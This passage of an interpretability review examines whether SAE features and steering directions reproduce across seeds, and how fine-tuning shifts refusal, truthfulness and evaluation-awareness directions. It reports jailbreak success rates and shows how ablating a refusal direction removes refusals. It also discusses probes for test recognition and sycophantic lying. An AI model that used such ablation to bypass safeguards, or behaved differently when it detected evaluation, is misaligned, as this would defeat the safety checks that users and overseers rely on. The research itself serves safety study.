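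Measuring several outcomes of an intervention narrows the choice of direction further. Adding any of Joad and colleagues' directions produced indistinguishable refusal rates, but the style of the refusals differed, as did the effect of removing each direction. Random vectors scaled to cause the same amount of side effect are a useful control, because they show how much change any disturbance would cause.

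Sparsity addresses a different ambiguity, how to divide a vector into parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat a mean difference as a mixture of several concepts. They match each activation from the positive data with the most similar one from the negative data, subtract, and train a small SAE on the differences, so that each difference is roughly a sum of a few decoder vectors. In a vector for unsafe responses, they found components related to rejecting requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour as expected. Sparsity rules out most rotations of the components, because rotated axes would need more active features to rebuild the same differences. It does not guarantee that training the SAE with another seed would produce the same components.

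Requiring agreement across environments, such as prompt formats, topics and languages, can remove whatever is specific to one of them. The vectors themselves have to agree, not just their effects, because many different vectors may work in every environment. One way to check this is to estimate the vector separately in each environment and keep what the estimates share.

How much a researcher can claim depends on which of these tests the direction has passed.

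| Evidence | Reasonable claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from disjoint data have a high cosine | The estimator gives a stable vector for this source | Whether the model relies on that vector |
| Two probes have a low cosine but score fresh prompts alike, overall and within each class | They are interchangeable as detectors on such prompts | Whether either can steer |
| Two steering vectors have a low cosine but change one score equally, and clearly more than random vectors do | They are interchangeable for that score at the tested strengths | Whether they represent one concept and have the same side effects |
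| Two directions differ by more than sampling error, but adding either has the same effect | The estimators have different population directions | Whether the model has two mechanisms |
| Removing one direction leaves the other's expression intact, and removing both does more than removing either | The model probably has more than one mechanism | How many there are |

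## Comparing sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn partly different features, even though sparsity rules out most rotations of a set of directions. A researcher who labels one feature "refusal" and steers with its decoder vector needs to know whether another training run would have produced the same feature.

### Why training has many near-equal solutions

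The SAE loss is nonconvex, so training can stop at many different local minima. Paulo and Belrose give this as the mathematical reason features vary between seeds. Nonconvexity alone doesn't explain why the minima contain such different features. Part of the explanation is that some concepts take up more than one dimension.

Suppose a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and the loss penalises the sum of the feature activations. With one feature along each axis, representing an activation of length 1 halfway between them takes 0.71 of each feature, for a total of 1.41. A third feature pointing at that activation would reduce the total to 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, unless the penalty is too strong, adding any in-between direction lowers the average loss, even though the two axes can already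 reconstruct the whole plane. Training can therefore lower the average loss by spreading extra features around the circle. Rotating all the features together leaves the average loss unchanged, so the data don't determine their orientation, and it varies with the seed.

The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token. They can still need many directions for a different reason. When a concept has more dimensions than the number of features that can be active at once, the SAE can only approximate it, and a closer approximation takes more directions. If the concept spans a plane and only one feature can be active at a time, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of features needed.

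The loss also does little to constrain features that are rarely or weakly active. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, replacing it with a different feature barely changes the average error.

Some data determine a unique set of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* considers activations that are sparse sums of single directions, with every combination of directions occurring at sufficiently varied strengths. It proves that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes such activations exactly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) list four conditions that two training runs must meet to converge on the same features as their data grow: they share an objective, their samples represent it, training approaches the best attainable loss, and the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features.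 Local minima violate the third condition, and the circle violates the fourth.

### The share of features that recur

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The runs differed only in their initial weights. Under their strict rule, a feature's encoder and decoder matches had to agree for it to count as shared.

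For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two seeds shared 42% of 32,768 features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in none of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly with more seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

A feature that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and activated on fragments inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some features that a researcher would find interpretable.

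ReLU SAEs, which penalize the sum of activations, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Among TopK SAEs, the overlap fell as the dictionary size or $k$ increased, and rose with longer training.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives newer figures on dictionary size, from SAEs trained on a Gemini text-embedding model. The last column is the share multiplied by the width.

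| Dictionary width | Active features, $k$ | Features with a match in another seed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,860 |

The share of recurring features falls with width, but their number keeps growing. This fits the paper's theory that larger dictionaries recover the most common features first and then rarer ones. The drop to 54.5% may not be due to width alone, because $k$ also doubled. Each embedding summarises a whole text in one vector, so the percentages may not hold for the residual stream.

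The same paper compared SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained on different data. About 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in each of the five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Features that were common in both datasets were more likely to match.

The amount of training data matters far more for feature recurrence than for reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small budgets with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features are reproducible.

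### Reappearance probability in 96 SAEs

A match between two runs may be luck, so Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each feature recurs. In June 2026 they reported on 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. All runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. For feature $i$ in one run, with decoder vector $e_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

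$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $e_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in run $s$, and $N = 95$ is the number of other runs. The estimate is simply the share of other runs that contain a similar decoder vector. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or at most 0.05 here. With only three other runs, a feature with a true probability of one half would still match every time in one case out of eight.

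The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Depending on the comparison, 45% to 52% of features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. Roughly four in ten fell between the two cutoffs.

Stable and unstable features differed in how often they were active and in how a language model described them. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable features. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

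For the masking test, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen features to zero. They masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the lower activity of the unstable ones. Masking stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to next-token prediction when they put the masked reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features therefore contribute little individually. This may be why they are unstable, because a loss that barely depends on a feature only weakly constrains its direction.

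The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. It also varied by layer, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10. Width had no consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 from 22% to 9% but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%.

The comparison of SAE types shows what ReLU's stability costs. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

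| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of $k$ at once | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

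The second and third rows have almost the same explained variance. At that level, the ReLU SAE is still more stable, but it needs nearly three times as many active features.

Other studies disagree about the ranking. *Position* reports an average matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs and finds them more consistent than standard ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) discuss this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* but don't settle it. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the results may differ because the studies had different numbers of dead features, which never activate.

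On synthetic data made from 9,000 known directions, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found, as Paulo and Belrose did, that ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. In one setting, the matching score between seeds was 0.94 for ReLU and 0.53 for TopK. But the ReLU SAEs scored only 0.78 against the true directions, so high agreement across seeds does not prove that the features are correct.

### Testing the claim of a reproducible subspace

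Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are different bases for the same region of activation space. If so, the individual vectors would differ between runs but span the same subspace.

Their first piece of evidence is an effective rank based on entropy, which is not the same as the variance ratio used earlier for sampling error. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder vectors and $q_j = \sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$, it is

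$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big).$$

The number of effective dimensions equals the full number of dimensions if all the singular values are equal, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. For equally large sets of features, the ratio of effective dimensions to the full 768 was 0.59 for features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, 0.65 for those that reappeared in at most 5%, and about 0.80 for stable features. Even random vectors don't reach a ratio of 1; random matrix theory gives about 0.80 for 768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, and more for larger sets. The unstable features are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but they still occupy 450 to 500 effective dimensions.

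By the $k/d$ rule, random subspaces of that size already overlap by 0.59 to 0.65, so an overlap of 0.6 between seeds would not be evidence of a shared subspace. Any two 451-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 134 dimensions.

The second piece of evidence is a direct comparison between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues took the leading $r$ singular directions of the unstable decoder vectors in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable vectors in run $s$ they capture:

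$$c(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}.$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable decoder vectors of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects onto the $r$ directions from run $a$. The share $c(r)$ that these directions capture was nearly as large as $w(r)$, the share that run $s$'s own leading directions capture.

That comparison gives an upper limit but no lower one. They report a random-subspace baseline for a synthetic model but not for GPT-2, where it would be $r/768$. A simple correction is to measure how much of the possible improvement over chance the other run achieves:

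$$\frac{c(r) - r/d}{w(r) - r/d}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.95 at $r = 451$. The corrected score is then 0.86 if $c$ is 0.90, but only 0.17 if $c$ is 0.65. Smaller values of $r$ are more informative because chance accounts for less of the result.

The agreement in GPT-2 is probably better than this simple baseline, since the unstable vectors are concentrated and the two curves nearly coincide. A stricter control would test whether the subspace is specific to unstable features. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which could pull the decoder vectors of all features towards the same dimensions. If the subspace is specific to unstable features, the leading directions of run $a$'s unstable features should capture more of run $s$'s unstable vectors than those of equally many stable features from run $a$.

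Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.67 and 0.73, and almost as high on other seeds as on the one used for training. If one feature in ten is unstable, labelling every feature unstable gives an F1 of only 0.18. The classifier's performance is some evidence that unstable features lie in a recognisable part of the space that stays the same across runs. The evidence that this part is a low-dimensional subspace is weaker.

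As in the eigengap examples, a subspace can be fixed while its basis is arbitrary. The Davis–Kahan theorem applies to the singular directions computed from the SAE features' decoder vectors, but not to the features themselves, because training an SAE is not an eigendecomposition. To use the theorem, $r$ must be chosen at a gap in the singular values. An effective rank of 0.6 doesn't show that such a gap exists, because a smoothly declining spectrum can give the same value. In that case, the subspace has no natural dimension.

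Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic model to test whether a shared subspace can produce unstable features. They built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of which could point anywhere and 20 of which lay in one plane. They made each activation by summing eight randomly chosen directions, then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The 80 unconstrained directions reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The subspaces the SAEs learned for those 20 overlapped across seeds clearly more than random subspaces did.

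Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the 0.25. Four vectors at right angles in a plane come within 45 degrees of every direction in it, and the resulting cosine of at least 0.71 is enough for a match. For matches to be rare, the learned vectors must either cluster in a few directions or lie partly outside the plane. In a 450-dimensional subspace, rotation easily prevents matches, because the best of 1,600 random candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.15. The synthetic model is a useful illustration, but its geometry is very different from GPT-2's.

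*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports chance levels for a similar test on a model that predicts protein structures. For each concept, it groups up to eight features with similar activation patterns in each seed and measures how much the groups' subspaces overlap. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.02 for eight features in 384 dimensions. A rotated basis of the same plane scored 1, as expected, but the groups for protein motifs scored low. Subspaces therefore may not reproduce across seeds, at least when features are grouped this way.

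### Whether matched features have the same effect

A feature with a close match in another SAE may still affect the model's output differently from that match. Li tested this in vision models by removing a feature's contribution from one layer, separately removing its match's contribution, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs.

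| Vision model and layer | SAE width | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

In an earlier run on DINOv2 layer 11, which Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features had a pass rate of 41%. Halving the width thus raised the rate by 29 percentage points. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors, so features do not pass the test by chance.

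In the three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but cosines this high did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above both thresholds failed. The error formula given earlier, which also accounts for when and how strongly the features are active, was a better predictor. With a limit of 0.25, it misclassified only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It takes little compute because it uses only activations at the edited layer.

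Li's results also bear on the claim about subspaces. If two runs only divided a shared subspace differently, a combination of several features from one run might replace a feature from the other that has no good match. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the contribution of each feature in the first. Among pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or below, at most 11 passed in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. To pass, the combined features must both span the right directions and be active on the right inputs. These were ReLU SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the result may not hold for language models, but the test would be easy to repeat there.

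### Remedies and their costs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAE runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. Its score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while two measures of how precisely interventions on features work fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09.

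The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to produce one. Tuning moved some features towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. Because the same runs supply both the features and the estimates of their stability, the estimated reappearance probabilities of the selected features are probably too high, and fresh runs would give a fairer estimate.

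**Grouping features into subspaces.** If a concept needs several dimensions, an SAE can learn a subspace for it instead of separate vectors. The method in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the features into groups and keeps the $s$ groups that respond most strongly to each token. All features in a chosen group can be active without counting further toward this limit, so adding in-between directions gives no advantage in training. A further penalty lowers the rank of groups that need fewer dimensions.

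The paper proves that the best solution recovers the concept's subspace exactly, but under strong assumptions:

- The activations contain a single concept and no noise, and are spread uniformly over a full sphere in its subspace.
- Only one group can be active at a time, and it has at least as many features as the concept has dimensions.
- The penalty is positive but below $t^2/m$, where $t$ is the sphere's radius and $m$ the concept's dimension.
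- Training finds the global minimum with unlimited data.

Real activations combine many concepts, and the theorem does not show that the encoder would identify the right groups in that case. Even where the theorem applies, it determines only each group's subspace, so the axes within a group can still vary by seed.

In GPT-2, the groups were better than ordinary features at telling apart members of a family, such as the days of the week, with 86% accuracy compared with 69% for the best alternative. The reconstruction preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.6% or more for ordinary SAEs, and automatic descriptions were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate. The main experiments used three seeds to measure the spread of these scores but did not match groups across seeds, so the method's predicted benefit for reproducibility remains untested.

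Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared encoder and decoder weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features still alive after training, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive with $k = 40$. If these percentages apply at that setting, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than in the shared fraction.

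Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an unregularised SAE with about 1,500 features would learn features similar to those of the regularised one. They did not test this, but it fits the higher match rates for small dictionaries.

In the reported trials, steering succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it, counting only features for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty met that condition, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

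In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) anchor the dictionary to data by requiring each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version permits small departures from this average. They found that ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had an average matched cosine of only about 0.5 across seeds, and that anchoring raised it considerably.

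Brzozowski and Chung attribute this improvement to how the dictionary is initialised. The method clusters the data and uses the cluster centres as initial decoder vectors, so every run begins with the same dictionary. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where two runs start apart and converge. Only stabilisation shows that the data determine the features. They compare runs on one vision model and Pythia-160M, measuring distance as one minus the average cosine similarity between matched features.

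| SAE | Distance between runs, vision / language | Share of variance explained, vision / language |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.94 |
| Anchored, shared start | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.76 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.91 |

Giving ordinary SAEs the shared start made the runs agree better than anchoring did, and damaged reconstruction less. In a separate test on the language model with random starts, the distance between anchored SAEs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, whereas ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. Brzozowski and Chung tried only one set of hyperparameters, so anchoring may do better with others. Their objection to comparing runs with the same start holds either way.

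They also found that cosines between cluster centres averaged 0.30 to 0.36 before centring and about zero afterwards. Without centring, the average activation forms part of every centre and makes unrelated vectors look alike.

### Checks before naming or steering with a feature

1. Train several more SAEs with different initial weights, and vary the order of the data too. Confirm that the decoder vectors start far apart. Published SAEs may not meet this condition. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it had the same initial seed.
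2. Estimate the feature's reappearance probability and report the number of runs. Ten matches in ten runs rule out only probabilities below 0.74 at the 95% level, and three in three rule out only those below 0.37.
3. Run the feature and its match on fresh text, and check that they are active on the same tokens with similar strength. Li's error formula combines this with the decoder cosine.
4. Remove or add each of the two features in turn and compare the model's outputs. Repeat with shuffled matches to see how much agreement arises by chance.
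5. Don't rely on a convincing description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still received high description scores although almost none recurred across seeds.
6. If the feature has no match, look for a group of features that spans a reproducible subspace. Choose its dimension at a gap, and compare the overlap with $r/d$ and with the overlap for equally many stable features.
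7. If there is no such subspace either, the decoder vector may still be useful for steering. Save the vector itself, since retraining may not reproduce it, and test it on fresh prompts against random vectors with the same amount of side effect. Success would justify using that vector on that model, but not the claim that the model has a "refusal feature".

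## Measuring how far fine-tuning moves a direction

In the previous sections, the model stayed fixed while the data or the seed changed. When fine-tuning changes the model, a direction can move even if its sampling error is negligible. A direction that barely moves can still lose its effect, because the layers that use it also change.

### What moves a mean difference

Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation for prompt $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i + \delta_i$. On the same prompts, the mean difference becomes

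$$r' = r + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \bar\delta_+ - \bar\delta_- ,$$

where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average changes on positive and negative examples. Anything that fine-tuning does equally to both classes cancels, however large it is. If training shifts every activation by the same vector, the mean difference stays exactly where it was, although a monitor's scores may move relative to its threshold.

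Only the part of $\Delta$ perpendicular to $r$ turns the direction. Let $a$ be the component of $\Delta$ along $r$ and $b$ the length of the rest. As long as $\|r\| + a$ is positive, the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{b}{\|r\| + a}.$$

Suppose the mean difference between harmful and harmless activations is $(10, 0)$ before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the harmful activations by $(1, 6)$ on average and the harmless ones by $(3, 2)$, then $\Delta = (-2, 4)$ and the new mean difference is $(8, 4)$, which is turned by 27 degrees and 11% shorter. If both classes had moved by $(3, 6)$, the mean difference would not have changed.

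A high cosine between activations before and after training therefore doesn't guarantee a stable direction. Suppose activations have length 100, the mean difference has length 30, and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 20 to harmful prompts only. Each harmful activation still has a cosine of 0.98 with its old value, but the mean difference can turn by 34 degrees.

### Separating drift from sampling noise

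1. Run both models on the same prompts and use the same layer, token position and units. If the models need different chat templates, repeat the comparison in a plain format to see how much the template contributes.
2. Keep the labels fixed. If the classes are "refused" and "answered", fine-tuning moves prompts from one class to the other, which changes the mean difference even if no activation changes.
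3. Split the prompts into halves $A$ and $B$, and compute a direction from each half in each model. Estimate the cosine between the two population directions as

$$c \approx \frac{\cos(r_A, r'_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(r_A, r_B)\,\cos(r'_A, r'_B)}},$$

   averaged over many splits.

4. Compute the same quantity for control directions built from unrelated labels on the same prompts.
5. If the budget allows, fine-tune a second time with another seed, and once on unrelated data.
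6. Report the angle, the change in length, and the sizes of $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$. The last two show which class moved.

The numerator in step 3 compares directions computed from different prompts, so their sampling errors are unrelated. These errors lower the cosine, and the denominator corrects for this. With split-half cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 and a cross-model cosine of 0.60, the corrected cosine is about 0.71, which means the direction has turned by about 45 degrees. The uncorrected cosine would give 53 degrees. Using all the prompts in both models tends to underestimate the turn, because the shared sampling errors make the two directions look more similar.

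Control directions are needed because training can move many directions at once. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions at one layer of Olmo 3 7B, across 39 checkpoints from the start of pretraining to the final assistant. They computed separate directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and all seven changed in nearly the same pattern, so most of the movement probably reflects a general reorganisation of the activations rather than a change specific to one kind of harm.

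Their results also show why the AUROC is a poor measure of drift. It was above 0.9 even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because harmful and harmless prompts contain different words. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Truthfulness, refusal and evaluation awareness

The best evidence that drift depends on the concept comes from Du, Li and colleagues, who compared the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The three models' truthfulness directions were very similar, and a probe from the base model worked about as well in the other two as their own probes did. But the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models.

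Part of that contrast may come from how the directions were measured. The truthfulness directions came from the same layer and the last token of the statement in all three models. The refusal directions came from the most effective position in each model, which was the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. The prompt templates differed as well. A mean difference can vary considerably between positions within one model, so the low cosine for refusal does not measure drift alone.

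The refusal direction can also be expected to change more because refusing was mostly new behaviour. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its mean difference probably reflects the topic of a request more than refusal. Post-training had to link refusal to that difference in topic, whereas the base model could already tell true statements from false ones.

Du, Li and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. These neurons scale the scores of all possible next tokens up or down with little effect on their order. The researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the change in confidence.

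The most precise figures for the stages of post-training concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a mean difference from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair indicating a real user and the other an evaluation. They compared four checkpoints of Olmo 3, including Think, the version trained to reason before answering.

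| Comparison | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Among SFT, DPO and Think | Cosine of at least 0.998, or under 4° | Cosine of at least 0.998, or under 4° |
| Base against the post-trained models | Cosine of 0.72, or 44° | Cosine of 0.83, or 34° |

Nearly all the change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Maruyama and Pace saw the same pattern for harmfulness in the 7B model, where the direction changed sharply from base to SFT and the directions after that were tightly clustered. The agreement is useful because the two studies used different concepts and prompts, though both examined the same family of models.

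Heidari and colleagues used only sixteen pairs, and the same ones at every checkpoint. If $\tau$ were 8 and the sampling errors were identical in both models, the earlier formula would give a true cosine of 0.58 for the observed 0.72, while the 0.998 would barely change. So the stability after SFT is convincing for these prompts, but the distance from the base model is uncertain. They also read the activation at the end of the chat template, which the base model may treat as ordinary text, so some of the change during SFT could come from learning the template.

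A comparison within each model avoids having to match coordinates or templates between models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional. They tested the probes on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions for the two tasks were also more alike in the base models. Qwen models gave similar results.

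This is consistent with the stability that Du, Li and colleagues found, because the direction for simple factual statements can stay in place while the direction for sycophantic lying moves away from it. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether reversing it would reduce sycophancy. A developer whose lie detector works on factual statements should retest it on sycophancy after each stage of post-training.

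### Refusal drift during instruction tuning

Training on harmless data can also move the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten passes through the data. They trained with LoRA on about 6,700 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

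The refusal direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. In the Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was strongest in the middle layers but also considerable in the late layers. The comparison does not show whether the refusal direction moved more than unrelated directions did.

Du, Fan and colleagues suspected that this drift was one reason the models became less safe. To test the idea, they added a penalty, which they call ProCon, to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$:

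$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\hat r_l^\top x_{l,j} - \hat r_l^\top x_{l,j}^{(0)}\right|\right].$$

Here $\hat r_l$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, $x_{l,j}$ is the current activation at token $j$ of the training response, and $x_{l,j}^{(0)}$ is the activation before fine-tuning. The penalty discourages changes in activations along the refusal direction. Fine-tuning used either a weak penalty throughout or a strong one at the start and none afterward.

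The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

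Reasoning accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The safety examples account for part of the result in the last row. On Llama 2, they lowered the success rate to 35.3% without any penalty. On Llama 3, a competing method using the same examples reached 11.0%, so ProCon's advantage there was small.

The decomposition explains why the extra examples might matter. The penalty limits $\hat r^\top\delta_i$ on the training data, which normally contain only harmless requests, so it restrains $\bar\delta_-$ directly but not $\bar\delta_+$. Even a perfect constraint on both classes would only set $a$ to zero. The classes would stay as far apart along the old direction as before, but $b$, the part that turns the mean difference, could still grow. The measured directions did drift less with the penalty, particularly in deeper layers, so the penalty must limit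 rotation indirectly.

These results show that the penalty protects safety, but they are weaker evidence that drift caused the damage. Any penalty that keeps activations near their old values also limits other changes. Testing an equally strong penalty along random directions would help show whether the damage came from drift or from those other changes.

### Differences between post-training methods

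The training objective also affects where the refusal direction ends up. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with each of three methods: plain SFT, SFT with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO, which learns from chosen and rejected responses. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and to a different place. In every model, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

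Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning creates a distinct way of computing refusal. The position after the instruction may instead play a different role in models that reason first, because they are about to write an analysis there rather than a refusal. Their decision may therefore appear in later tokens. Computing the direction at the point where each model begins its final answer would help distinguish these explanations. Some differences in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3 may also be noise, since the bootstrapped directions were least stable there.

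The SFT and ORPO versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar directions but differed widely in how often jailbreaks succeeded. The cosine between their directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in the later layers, which still indicates a large common component. But jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 44% of the time against the SFT model and only 3% against the ORPO model. A mean difference measures how the model separates two sets of ordinary prompts, but not how reliably jailbroken prompts land on the correct side or how strongly later layers respond.

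### Whether a steering vector keeps its effect

A truthfulness vector taken from a model before fine-tuning usually still steers the model afterwards. Du, Li and colleagues added truthfulness vectors to make models call true statements false and vice versa, and measured the change as a share of the largest possible change. In the Llama SFT and Instruct models, the base model's vectors produced shares between 0.66 and 0.92, always within 0.04 of those from the models' own vectors. The results for Mistral 7B were equally close. The researchers added each vector at its original length, so a longer vector could have made up for some rotation.

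Refusal vectors transferred less well. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts.

| Intervention | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no intervention | 99% | 98% |
| Remove the model's own direction | 79% | 1% |
| Remove the SFT model's direction | Same as above | 36% |
| Remove the base model's direction | 99% | 95% |
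| Harmless prompts, no intervention | 1% | 0% |
| Add the model's own direction | 100% | 100% |
| Add the SFT model's direction | Same as above | 98% |
| Add the base model's direction | 85% | 8% |

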